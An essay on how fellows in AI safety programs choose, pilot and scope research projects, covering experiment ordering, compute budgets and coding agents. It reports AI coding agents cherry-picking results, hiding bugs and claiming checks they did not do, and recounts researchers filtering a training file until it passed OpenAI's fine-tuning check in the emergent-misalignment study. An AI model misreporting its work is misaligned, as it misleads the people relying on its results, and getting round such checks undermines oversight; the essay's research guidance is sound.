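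Mentors are the obvious people to ask about existing work, and Nanda considers it part of a supervisor's job to keep fellows from reinventing it. A mentor is also far more likely than a fellow to hear about unpublished work in the mentor's area, which is another reason for Merizian's preference. A shared pitch session also helps, because dozens of researchers learn what the others have in mind.

Fellows in remote programs can't find out over dinner whether someone else is already working on their question, so they need to ask. A fellow could send a three-sentence description of the question to the two or three groups most likely to be working on it, ideally through the mentor. This takes perhaps two hours, so it makes sense to do it before spending a week on pilot experiments. Asking again before committing is also worthwhile, especially after a long exploration or a gap of several months.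 A stranger might take the idea, but at this stage it is seldom worth much without the work.

A fellow who finds another group working on the same question can sometimes keep it. If the fellow is there to learn, repeating someone's experiment is good practice, and comparing results gives unusually clear feedback. If the mentor needs a dataset, the other group may share theirs. A fellow who needs a paper has the most to lose and should probably look for a related question. For example, a fellow studying whether models refuse more harmful requests when they suspect they are being tested might learn that another group is about to publish on that question. The fellow could ask which models and kinds of request the group has covered, and study one it has left out.

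## How can a mentor tell in the first weeks whether a question will yield a result?

A question that nobody else is working on may still have no interesting answer, and a fellow with seven weeks needs to learn that well before week six. Mentors therefore look for an *early signal*, a result in the first days or weeks that helps them judge whether the whole project is likely to succeed. Fellows usually get one by running a *pilot experiment*, a small, quick test of whether an idea shows any effect, before they build the full experiment.

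### Cheap tests

Often the quickest test is to try the idea on an existing model. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has worked with MATS and Astra fellows, gives an example from his own work. He wanted to fine-tune language models (train them further on a smaller set of examples) using people's written comments about the models' answers. He first spent a day or two putting such comments into a model's prompt. The model seemed to learn from them, which was a good reason to go on to fine-tuning. If it hadn't, he would have lost only a day or two.

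The same approach suits the fellow from the earlier example, who wants to know whether models refuse harmful requests more often when the requests look like tests. The fellow can type ten requests into a chat window, each with and without a hint about testing, and have a first impression by the end of the afternoon. This is a sensible start even if the mentor wants to detect the model's suspicion from its internal activity, because the fellow can then begin with the requests where the hint changed the model's behavior.

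When an idea requires training a model, the fellow can start with a small run. Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, recommends first getting the code to work on the smallest model available and training on a small amount of data to see whether anything happens. He would rather run several quick, rough experiments that test an idea from different angles than put a lot of effort into one. For any plan, he asks how he could find out as fast as possible that the idea won't work.

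Data is also worth testing early. Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) describes a project that requires preparing a large dataset and then training a model on it. Both steps are slow and either could fail. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples, reading some of them and computing a few summary statistics, which removes most of the doubt about the data with a small part of the work.

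He also suggests cheating on a difficult component to see how well the whole system could do at best. Suppose a fellow plans a monitor that summarizes what an AI agent has done and then judges whether the summary looks suspicious. The fellow could write ten summaries by hand and give them to the judge. If the judge still misses the bad behavior, a better summarizer won't help.

Perez gives two warning signs that a question will be hard to pilot. The first is an experiment that takes more than a day from start to result, since the fellow can't run it overnight and read the result in the morning. A fellow with a one-day cycle gets about 35 attempts in seven weeks, compared with seven for a one-week cycle. The second is a month of work before the first experiment can run, which would take more than half of the project time in a ten-week term. He allows exceptions for very good ideas. For example,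 he thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard way of training models on people's judgments, may have taken many months of skilled work at OpenAI to set up.

He also sees the opposite mistake. He says many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment and get discouraged because somebody has written a good critique of every idea, when an hour's experiment would have taught them more.

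A pilot can't show whether the answer matters. To find out, Perez writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, and sends them to people whose judgment he trusts. He finds that the most useful comment at this stage is that the project wouldn't be important even if it succeeded completely. A fellow can write those two pages in a morning and should probably do it in the same week as the pilot.

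### Which step to do first

Most projects have several steps that must all work. Steinhardt used to start with the easy ones, and often hit an obstacle at the hard one that made most of the finished work useless. He came to prefer ordering the steps by how much he would learn from each per hour.

Suppose a project needs two steps, A and B, and fails if either fails. Step A takes time tA and works with probability pA, and step B takes time tB and works with probability pB. The fellow learns whether a step works only after finishing it, and abandons the project if it doesn't.

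A fellow who starts with A always spends tA, and spends tB only if A works. The expected time is therefore

tA + pA × tB

For a fellow who starts with B it is

tB + pB × tA

Starting with A is quicker on average when the first sum is smaller than the second. Collecting the terms gives tA × (1 − pB) < tB × (1 − pA), and dividing both sides by tA × tB gives

(1 − pA) / tA > (1 − pB) / tB

The fellow should divide each step's chance of failure by the weeks it takes, and start with whichever of A and B has the higher result.

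For example, a project might have a one-week pilot with a 50% chance of working and a four-week build with a 90% chance, and stop if either fails. The pilot should come first because its chance of failure per week of work is 0.5, compared with 0.025 for the build. The expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0 weeks with the pilot first and 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks with the build first.

The averages understate the difference for someone with seven weeks. The chance that both steps work is 45% in either order. But if the pilot comes first, a fellow whose project fails usually knows after one week and has six left for something else. The pilot works and the build then fails only 5% of the time. If the build comes first, the fellow has a 55% chance of spending four or five weeks on a project that then fails. Building first would make sense only if the fellow were more than 97.5% sure that the pilot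 would work, and in that case there would be hardly any reason to run a pilot.

The same rule applies to longer projects, where the steps go in order of chance of failure per week, highest first. Say the project above also needs two weeks of ratings from human volunteers, with an 80% chance of getting usable ones. The ratings' chance of failure is 20% over two weeks, or 0.1 per week, which puts them between the pilot and the build. That order takes 3.6 weeks on average, compared with 3.9 if the ratings come last.

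People often notice that a step is failing before they finish it, so Steinhardt has a second version of the rule that treats failure as equally likely at any moment. He tries both versions on a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. The first version puts the short task first, and the second puts the long task first. But under the first version, the two orders differ by only six minutes on average, and nobody can estimate probabilities well enough for that to matter. The rule is useful when the order makes a large difference, as it does for most pilots and builds.

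The calculation also counts a failed project as worth nothing, which isn't always true. If the mentor will use a dataset whatever the pilot shows, building it before the pilot wastes less than calculated.

### How many pilots fit in a term

A fellow whose first pilot fails can try another question. Suppose, for illustration, that each one-week pilot independently has a 30% chance of producing a signal. The chance that n pilots all fail is then 0.7ⁿ, so two pilots give a 51% chance of at least one signal.

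Each pilot also uses up a week. By the earlier estimate, a ten-week MATS term leaves a little over eight weeks for both choosing a question and working on it, and a twelve-week term leaves a little over ten.

| One-week pilots | Chance of at least one signal | Weeks left, 10-week term | Weeks left, 12-week term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 51% | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 66% | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 76% | 4 | 6 |
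| 5 | 83% | 3 | 5 |

If the full experiment and the write-up take five weeks, a fellow has time for three pilots in a ten-week term and five in a twelve-week term. The two extra weeks raise the chance of finding something to finish from 66% to 83%. Most fellows won't run all of these pilots, since they stop at the first signal. Each pilot takes a week, but later ones add less. The second raises the chance by 21 percentage points and the fifth by seven.

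Writing takes more of the remaining weeks than people expect. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) tells his fellows to start writing a month before a conference deadline, partly because people notice missing experiments only when they try to explain their findings. If the deadline is the end of a ten-week term, a fellow would start writing around week six. Someone who ran five pilots would not have begun the main experiment by then.

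Making pilots shorter helps more than running more of them. Suppose a two-day pilot is cruder and has only a 20% chance of showing a signal. A fellow can run five in two weeks, with a 67% chance of at least one signal, compared with 51% for two one-week pilots.

The table's probabilities are too high when the pilots depend on the same assumption. Suppose a fellow has four ideas for detecting a certain kind of deception, and there is a 50% chance that the model never deceives in that way. If it does, each pilot has a 60% chance of a signal. A single pilot therefore has a 30% chance of a signal. If the four pilots were independent, the chance of at least one signal would be 76%, but it is only 49% because half the time none of them can work. The fellow should first check whether the model deceives in that way. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realizing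 that they were all failing for the same reason, and that he had had the evidence within a couple of weeks.

Fellows can also run pilots side by side, and pairs of fellows often do. Perez advises junior researchers against splitting their time, because each project comes with a fixed overhead of meetings, papers and code to keep in mind. He guesses that a first-time researcher spending 20 hours a week on a project gets almost nothing done beyond this overhead. His guess is probably too pessimistic for the narrow projects that SPAR mentors define in advance, which have less overhead. But it does suggest that a part-time fellow should finish one pilot before starting the next.

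### From a first result to a paper

Few researchers publish an account of how a project looked in its first days. Jan Betley published one for *Emergent Misalignment*, which MATS lists among its publications because one of his co-authors, Daniel Tan, was a fellow. The team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that it also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance asserting that AI should enslave humans. Betley doesn't describe it as a fellowship project, but a fellow could have run the first experiments.

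As he tells it in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, the team had submitted a different paper, about whether models know what behavior they have learned in training, to a conference with an October 1, 2024 deadline. They could have published it right away but decided to strengthen it with more experiments. One candidate was an experiment they had earlier been unable to run. They had wanted to train a model to write insecure code and ask whether it knew, but OpenAI's automatic check had rejected their training file.

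Betley tried again, removing examples that looked suspicious, such as code with a variable called "evil_payload." He then had GPT-4o score the remaining examples for how suspicious they would look to a layperson, and searched for the cutoff that kept the most examples while passing the check. Once he had a fine-tuned model, he asked it about things outside the plan, including how aligned it was with human values. It gave itself a much lower rating than the original model gave itself.

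He told his colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. They then repeatedly asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and eventually it gave a clearly misaligned answer. The early signal was that one answer and a low self-rating.

To turn this into a paper, the team had to measure how often it happened and rule out more ordinary explanations. The obvious one was that fine-tuning had worn away the model's safety training, so the team compared their model with others they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but didn't show the broad misbehavior, while the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests and misbehaved elsewhere. The napalm refusal, which must have looked like evidence against the idea, fits this pattern. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published the work in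 *Nature* on January 15, 2026, more than fifteen months after the deadline for the paper it grew out of.

Betley thinks they were very lucky to find the effect, because it was strong with 6,000 training examples and very weak with 2,000, so they would probably have missed it with a stricter file check. It was also much stronger in GPT-4o than in any open model they tried. Someone following the advice to start with the smallest model and a little data could have run the same experiment, found nothing and dropped the question.

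The number of answers mattered too. With the final wording of the "three thoughts" question, the model gives a misaligned answer about 5% of the time. Someone who asked ten times would have had a 40% chance of seeing at least one such answer, and would have needed about 60 attempts to reach 95%. Collecting another hundred answers from a finished model usually takes little time or compute, so a fellow should do that before dropping an idea. Retraining on three times the data takes more of both and is worth doing only for ideas that seemed likely from the start.

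A pilot that finds nothing should lower the fellow's confidence in the idea, but it doesn't rule the idea out. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a pilot would detect a real effect 60% of the time. If the first pilot finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls to 29%. If a second also finds nothing, and was designed differently enough that it wouldn't miss the effect for the same reasons, the chance falls to 14%. At 29%, an unusually important idea may deserve another two days, but hardly another two weeks.

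### Promising results that are wrong

The opposite error, believing a false signal, wastes more time because the fellow goes on to build the full experiment. Suppose 30% of a fellow's questions have a real effect behind them, and a quick pilot shows a signal for 80% of those and for 20% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, 24 real ones and 14 empty ones produce a signal, so only 63% of the questions with a signal are real. It is worth spending a day or two repeating the pilot on fresh data, because at the same error rates, 87% of the questions that show a signal both times are real.

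Running more pilots raises the chance of a false signal. With the same invented error rates, a fellow who tries four questions that all lead nowhere has a 59% chance of seeing at least one signal. A signal in the fourth pilot therefore deserves more checking than a fellow who is running out of weeks usually gives it.

Small samples cause some of these errors. If a fellow tests 20 pairs of requests and the hint about testing changes the model's response in only three, all in the expected direction, chance would produce that agreement one time in eight. If the hint changes six responses, all in the expected direction, chance would produce that agreement one time in 64. Another afternoon of writing requests may be enough to get from three to six.

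Other errors come from overlooking another possible explanation. Nanda often dismisses papers because the researchers didn't check a simple, boring explanation, and he estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't skeptical enough. A reader repeated the owl experiment from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, and then asked the trained model for its *least* favorite animal. It answered "owl" about 1% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The trained model also favored the word when he asked for any three-letter word. Some of the apparent preference could therefore have been a general tendency to say "owl."

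The broader finding doesn't depend on that one word, because Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behavior, through both numbers and written reasoning, and found that models could pass on traits through code too. But a fellow with only the owl result in week two would have needed the reader's extra questions, which take almost no effort to ask. The same project could also have missed a real effect. With one small model, the team had more success when they began the test question with a few numbers, so that it resembled the training data.

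AI coding assistants have made pilots much faster but have also added a source of false signals. The Team Shard fellow who wrote about early 2026 used Claude for nearly all his code. He found that it cherry-picked results and dismissed evidence against an idea as noise. It reported that it had checked a dataset after looking at only a small part of it. When he wanted to compare two datasets blind, it often left the name of the behavior in the file name. Newer models may do better, but reading 20 random examples by hand takes a few minutes and would catch most of these problems.

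### Weekly review

After the pilot, the mentor's main chance to catch a failing project is the weekly meeting. Team Shard met on Thursday mornings, and the fellow said the whole week revolved around that meeting. He and his teammate used slides, and he recommends adding each week's slides to the front of a single deck, with example prompts and training data at the back, so that everyone can return to earlier results. At these meetings, the pair dropped some ideas for good and brought others back in a better form.

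The meeting worked as a test because the pair had to show what they had run, whereas a fellow who only describes progress can make a weak week sound fine. The fellow regretted not logging his mistakes, because he repeated some and had to rerun otherwise sound experiments. He also found a limit to how much he could bring to the meeting. He could keep track of two unrelated experiments that Claude ran at once, but when he tried four, all of them had serious logical flaws.

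An experiment that plainly failed is easy to deal with in such a meeting. Perez thinks projects more often get stuck because they are making some progress, but not fast enough. Each week brings a slightly encouraging but inconclusive result, and the fellow keeps going because another week would always achieve something. Perez advises comparing the project with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing.

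Perez learned this on a project to test whether models say they want power. A contractor was writing the test questions, and each round took about a week. Perez spent a fifth of his time on the project, alongside a main project that had some results. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the questions, and by the end of the weekend he had a large set of working tests. He dropped his main project without much thought because this one was so much more promising.

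A fellow can't easily run a second project for comparison, but can keep a two-page description of one. If the current project has stalled, Perez would pause it for a week and pilot the alternative. A ten-week term probably leaves time to do this only once, and only before about week five.

Nanda suggests a weekly review that fellows can do without the mentor, with questions such as what the goal is, what took the most time and what still confuses them. He suggests that newcomers try a different approach after about five hours without learning anything new, and consider a different question after about two days. For early projects he favors sprints of one to two weeks, after which the fellow moves on unless the work is going really well.

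These limits suit someone who tends to cling to an idea. Nanda warns that others switch so often that they never explore anything properly, and that people usually know which type they are. Steinhardt adds that one failed experiment rules out very little, because there may be many other ways to try the same idea. He asks why it failed. If the cause would affect every version, the fellow can reasonably drop the whole idea. If the cause was specific to that attempt, such as a badly worded prompt, the fellow has learned little about the idea itself.

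It helps if the fellow and mentor agree before a pilot on what would count as failure. They could write down something like "if refusal rates differ by less than five points across 100 pairs, we stop." Otherwise a fellow who has spent a week on the pilot will find reasons to think a three-point difference is interesting.

### Questions that give no early signal

Looking for early signals favors questions that people can answer quickly. One reader of Perez's interview called his approach a recipe for mediocre projects that would reliably produce papers but that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects, and that his approach is controversial among alignment researchers. He defends it by arguing that some existing research directions are promising and short of people. Someone who thinks the existing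 directions are poor should work differently.

Fellows are mostly in the position Perez describes, where a mentor has a direction and they need to get something done within it. He says his approach is less effective for juniors who lack that guidance. The reader's complaint applies more to the mentor, who may fill a project list with whatever is easiest to pilot.

Perez also accepts that quick experiments don't suit every question. Sometimes researchers are unsure what would be worth showing, and no experiment can settle that. Perez's colleague Evan Hubinger once spent a week thinking about which kinds of misbehaving model would be useful to build on purpose. This partly led their team to "sleeper agents," models with hidden bad behavior that safety training sometimes failed to remove.

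Theory projects can still fail early, with reading and conversation serving as the pilot. Three MATS fellows in the theorist John Wentworth's stream describe one case in *How (not) to choose a research project*. They wanted a general method for finding precise mathematical definitions of intuitive concepts such as roundness, and hoped to apply it later to ideas like agency. After reading some work by the physicist E. T. Jaynes and talking to Turner, they decided that the project was bad and started choosing again, all within their first three weeks.

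Mentors can also test mathematical ideas quickly. Steinhardt looks for a counterexample before trying to prove a claim, works through a simplified case, or runs a simulation to see whether the claim seems true. A counterexample to one step of a proof can rule out a technique in an afternoon. These tests are better at showing that an idea is wrong than that it will yield a result, so a theory fellow's idea may pass all of them and still have produced nothing by week ten.

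Slow training runs are harder to work around. A fellow can use a smaller model or stop the run early, but some effects appear only in large models or after long training, and emergent misalignment was weak in the low-compute versions a fellow would try first. If the shortest informative run takes three weeks, the fellow gets two attempts in a ten-week term and no time to act on the second result. The mentor could run the first experiment before the fellow arrives and offer the project only if it shows something. Otherwise, the project is better suited to a fellow who already has a place in an extension.

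## How do projects avoid spending the term on setup?

A fellow can't get an early signal from a pilot until the project's *infrastructure* is in place, meaning the code, data, models and computing setup needed for the first experiment. Experiments done by typing requests into a chat window need almost no infrastructure. A fellow who starts by writing training code from scratch may still be writing it in week four.

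### What the first experiment needs

The fellow studying whether models refuse more often when a request looks like a test can easily try ten requests by hand, but the full experiment needs thousands of answers from several models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI charge for each answer through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model instead, but running one takes GPUs, the specialized chips that do most of the computing in AI.

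The fellow also needs a dataset, here the pairs of requests, and evaluation code that sends the requests, saves the answers and identifies the refusals. If the project goes on to fine-tuning, it also needs training code and storage for every model it produces.

Much of the setup time goes into making these pieces work together. Fellows in MATS's 2024 extension mostly managed with existing documentation, but they wanted more help with storing results, keeping software versions the same across a team, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

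Setup takes up a larger share of a fixed-term project because the fellow has little time to reuse it. Suppose the training code for a project takes three weeks. A staff researcher who reuses it for five projects spends the equivalent of three working days on it per project. A fellow with seven weeks and one project spends 43% of the term on it. Staff researchers also tend to join teams that have already built most of what a new project needs, while a fellow may be learning everything at once. The Team Shard fellow had never used a GPU before MATS, and he went through several setups before finding one he was happy with. Each time, he thought his current setup was fast because he didn't know how much better it could be.

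Setup also delays the pilot. A fellow who builds for three weeks and then runs a one-week pilot that fails has three weeks left for another question, although some of the code may carry over. If the fellow had tested the riskiest step first, six weeks would have remained. For a SPAR fellow with 65 hours, even two days of setup take up a quarter of the project, so a project that short should need little beyond API access and a short script.

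### Using what already exists

Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that they will mostly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs. This spares fellows from learning an internal codebase that they may never use again. They can also keep working with the same tools after the term, and other researchers can repeat their work.

Using a public API to avoid setup narrows the choice of questions. A fellow can see what Claude writes but can't examine its internal activity, so interpretability projects generally have to use open models, which are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. Companies also decide how outsiders may train their models. OpenAI's automatic check, for instance, rejected the first file of insecure code from the team that later found emergent misalignment.

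For many projects, the basic tools already exist. TransformerLens, an open-source library, loads an open model and lets a researcher read or change its internal activity while it runs. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, handles the routine parts of testing a model, such as sending questions, scoring answers and keeping logs. Fellows in the 2024 extension named both as good places to start. The training Nanda runs before his main program teaches candidates the interpretability tools, so they don't have to learn them during the term. Some mentors select for people who already know the tools they need. According to MATS, one stream on monitoring AI systems prefers applicants who know Inspect or ControlArena, a set of ready-made experiments on keeping untrustworthy models under control.

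Good tools also change which projects fit a fellowship. In a reply to Hughes and Perez's *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Nanda said that interpretability experiments often take minutes or seconds, and that a project may consist almost entirely of testing whether ideas work. A fellow who does not have to wait for training runs can spend most of a short term on the research question.

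In their post, Hughes and Perez share two code repositories that speed up experiments on language models. Hughes was a MATS fellow and later taught a workshop on engineering practice that other fellows found useful. Perez gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight when he describes a strong collaborator, and part of that skill is knowing which tools exist.

In the large MATS stream that Anthropic researchers lead, mentors generally share infrastructure, so a fellow can start from code that already runs, and other fellows have probably hit the same errors. Shared code helps less when a project is unlike earlier ones, because the fellow has to understand the code and then change it. Before the term, a mentor can check how well the code suits a project by trying to run a small version of the proposed experiment. If that takes the mentor more than an afternoon, it will take a newcomer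 much longer.

### Renting GPUs by the job

The Team Shard fellow at first struggled to run enough experiments. He began planning his days around leaving a batch of training runs going from midnight to about eight. Then he noticed that using 32 GPUs for half an hour cost about the same as using two GPUs for eight hours, since both come to 16 GPU-hours. He switched to 32 GPUs and made much faster progress.

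If a GPU costs $3 an hour, a batch that uses 16 GPU-hours costs $48. A fellow who runs one batch a night gets 35 rounds of results in seven five-day weeks. If each batch took half an hour, the fellow could run three a day, which would give 105 rounds over the same period and cost $720 a week. In practice, the fellow would then be limited by how quickly they can understand one result and decide what to try next.

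The trick works only when a batch consists of separate runs, such as the same experiment with different datasets or training settings. One long training run can't be split into 32 pieces that easily. His software also took two to six minutes to load on each machine. If the provider charges for that time, using 32 machines adds one to three GPU-hours to the original 16.

He kept his datasets and trained models on a two-terabyte drive at RunPod, a company that rents out GPUs. He edited code on a cheap machine without a GPU, which stayed connected to the drive. He rented a single GPU to check that an experiment worked, and only then rented many for the real run. Since every machine wrote to the same drive, he could shut them down without losing anything. But the GPUs had to be in the same data center as the drive, and sometimes there weren't enough free.

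He now recommends starting with Modal, a service that runs code on rented GPUs without the user having to manage any machines. It costs about one and a half times as much, which adds $24 to a 16-hour batch at the assumed price. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 for a 40-hour week, or about $96 an hour, so Modal is worth the extra money if it saves a fellow 15 minutes per batch.

Some of the setup can be arranged in advance. He advises new fellows to ask in their first week for accounts with several providers, with about $100 on each, and see which they like. A mentor could save them the comparison by recommending one.

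### What the compute budget allows

In early 2026 MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing, then doubled this to $2,000 for the summer 2026 cohort to encourage more ambitious projects. The Team Shard fellow and his teammate asked for $3,000 on top of their allowance, and a few fellows who used reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month.

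The table converts these sums into GPU time at the same assumed price of $3 an hour. Real prices vary a lot between chips and providers.

| Budget | Total | GPU-hours | GPUs running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, early 2026, 12 weeks | $12,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| MATS, summer 2026, 12 weeks | $24,000 | 8,000 | 4 |
| Costly reinforcement-learning project, 3 months | over $40,000 | over 13,300 | about 6 |
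| Anthropic Fellows, 4 months | $60,000 | 20,000 | about 7 |

All of these budgets are enough to test existing models. Suppose the fellow has 2,000 pairs of requests and collects ten answers to each request, at 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. That makes 20 million tokens per model, which cost $300 at an assumed $15 per million. Testing five models would cost $1,500.

Fine-tuning small open models is affordable too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each repeat took about seven GPU-hours, or $21. At that price, a fellow who tried three datasets with four training settings each, and ran each combination three times, would spend about $760 on 36 runs. Even the older MATS allowance would cover that in a week.

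Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must write many answers at each training step before it can learn from them. The $40,000 projects cost roughly $3,100 a week, three times the allowance at the time. One fellow on the newer MATS allowance still could not cover that, but two fellows who pooled theirs would have $4,000 a week. Anthropic's budget would just cover such a project for one person. None of these budgets would pay for training a large language model from scratch or for repeatedly fine-tuning the largest open models.

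Published papers are a poor guide to the cost of a similar project because few say what the failed experiments cost. Before MATS, the Team Shard fellow assumed he could have paid for his own research out of his salary. He now thinks this is largely impossible, and would like papers to state how much computing all their experiments used, including the early ones that failed. A mentor who estimates a budget from the runs in a finished paper should probably double or triple it. It also makes sense to ask for extra money before committing to a question, because a fellow who runs out in week eight can't easily shrink a half-finished experiment.

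### What coding agents have changed

By late 2026, fellows can hand much of the setup to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and debugs code with little help. To test how far this goes, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a supply of GPU time. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

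The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only error that stopped them was a bug in the software that ran the agents, which the researchers patched. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

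In the earlier example of a one-week pilot and a four-week build, starting with the build added almost two weeks on average. If an agent cuts the build to one week, starting with it adds two days. The pilot should still come first, but the order matters much less.

Research judgment improved much less. The reviewers rejected both papers. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the researchers had tried first, but dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five. Both left more than half of their API money unspent. When other AI systems criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. A second system, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems on one of the questions.

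A fellow who lets an agent run the pilots could lose good ideas in the same way. Before accepting that a pilot found nothing, the fellow should ask how small an effect it could have detected, and perhaps pay for a larger sample with some of the money the agent would have left unspent.

Agents also produce false signals. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In one task, a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models in the pilot could do. A fellow who reads only the agent's summary would take this for an early signal. Looking at ten of the failed runs would have shown the mistake.

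Newer models have the same weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a high rank there doesn't mean a model can do this work unaided. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let an agent be the only reviewer of its own experiment.

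The Team Shard fellow used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the first months of 2026. He said Claude cherry-picked results and hid bugs. It would put a green tick beside the fact that a dataset had 500 rows, but give much less prominence to the fact that the rows contained no answers. When he asked it to judge 150 responses for flattery, it tended to search for likely words or read fewer than a tenth of them. He got better results by having it write a script that sent each response to another model, though even then it sometimes checked only a few.

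He responded by making checking easier. Claude wrote him a small program that displayed the data in readable form, and he said this got him to actually look at it. Another script put all his graphs on one interactive page. An agent can write such tools in a few minutes, and a fellow will use them every day. Even with these tools, he kept to two main experiments at a time and used a third or fourth agent for small jobs such as making graphs.

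The time an agent saves therefore depends on how much of its work a person has to check. The mentor who wants 2,000 pairs of requests might once have needed three or four weeks of a fellow's time. An agent can draft the pairs in a day, but reading them at one to two minutes each takes 33 to 67 hours, so the job still needs one or two weeks. The same agent could write the evaluation code in an hour, and 20 test cases would show whether it works. Projects that were mostly engineering have shrunk a great deal, and more than those that depend on careful reading.

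Projects that depend on a new idea have hardly shrunk. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time and achieved at most 15% of the published technique's improvement. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a larger experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, the length of a MATS term. People chose the topics and set up the hardware and budgets, and the agents wrote the code and the papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' work was rigorous but less novel than human research, and that people still had to guide it.

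Those agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. A fellow can ask a coding agent to do the same on a smaller scale, so that a mentor who doubts a figure in the weekly meeting can open the file it came from.

Agents also cost money. The Team Shard fellow used a $200-a-month subscription, which MATS paid for, while the agents in the NeurIPS experiment each cost up to about $1,500 over six days. An agent that works unattended can cost more in a week than the $1,000 MATS used to allow for all of a fellow's computing. The subscription is enough for most fellows, since they can't check the output of a round-the-clock agent.

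### When building first is right

Some projects consist of building a tool. One MATS stream builds realistic tests of defensive cybersecurity skills, and two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on open-source software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. Their mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, had helped develop the method at Anthropic, so the fellows could concentrate on making it usable with open models without first having to find out whether it worked at all.

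Whether a tool is worth building depends mostly on how many people are likely to use it. If a tool takes a fellow five weeks to build and saves each later user one week, it makes up for the time spent after five users, or a few more if someone has to maintain it. Coding agents have raised the number of users needed. If an agent can write a rough version in two days, the finished tool saves each user at most two days and needs about 13 users to make up for the five weeks. A fellow should probably ask an agent for the rough version before proposing to spend a term on the finished tool. This applies less to tests for models than to general software, because much of the value of tests lies in well-chosen cases and carefully checked answers.

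A longer term also helps. Three weeks of building take up 43% of a seven-week project but about 17% of Anthropic's four-month term. With a six-month MATS extension after the main program, the share falls to roughly 9%. A fellow who isn't sure of getting an extension can't count on that extra time, and may end the term with working software but no results.

The third good reason is that the mentor's team will use and maintain the tool. Models and software libraries change quickly, so a tool can stop working within months of the fellow's last day. A team that relies on it has a reason to fix it, provided the fellow leaves code that other people can use.

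The fellow should get a tiny version working from end to end before making any part of it good. For a set of tests, that could mean five test cases, one model and a score. The fellow then learns early whether the scores mean anything and how long the work takes. Suppose the first five cases take eight working days. A seven-week project has 27 days left, and if running the models and writing up take ten of them, the remaining 17 are enough for about ten more cases. The fellow would know in week two that a plan for 100 cases was unachievable.

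## What does a plan for a ten-week project look like?

A fellow who finds out in week two that the plan is too big can cut it much more easily if they decided, before the first full experiment, what the project should claim at the end and what to drop if time runs short. The example here is a project to test whether language models refuse harmful requests more often when the requests look like safety tests. The fellow works alone and full-time on the dates of MATS's autumn 2026 cohort, September 28 to December 4.

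### Start with the claim

The fellow first writes the claim with letters in place of the numbers. For example, the claim might be that three models from different companies refuse harmful requests X percentage points more often when an added line makes the request look like a test, and that an irrelevant line of the same length changes the refusal rate by only Y points.

To fill in X and Y, the fellow needs about 500 harmful requests, each in four versions. One is plain, one has a line saying that the request is part of an evaluation, one has details that look made up, such as a company called Acme Corp, and one has the irrelevant line. Ten answers to each version make 20,000 answers per model, which cost about $150 at the token price assumed earlier.

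This plan is already smaller than a first sketch, which might have had five models, four kinds of hint and a search for signs of suspicion in the models' internal activity. Crossley and Maini (2025), in *Ten simple rules for early-career researchers supervising short-term student projects*, tell supervisors to define the scope and then halve it, because a scope that feels about right is probably too big. They also warn against projects in which every step has to go right. In this plan, the fellow can lose a model or a hint and still have something to report.

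The smallest version of the project worth publishing tests the explicit hint and the irrelevant line on two models from different companies and reports the results in a blog post. With only one model, readers couldn't tell whether the effect was a quirk of that model.

If the hints make no difference, the fellow's fallback is to publish the 500 requests and report that the data rule out an effect above roughly three points. People who test models would find that useful, although the result would only apply to hints as obvious as these.

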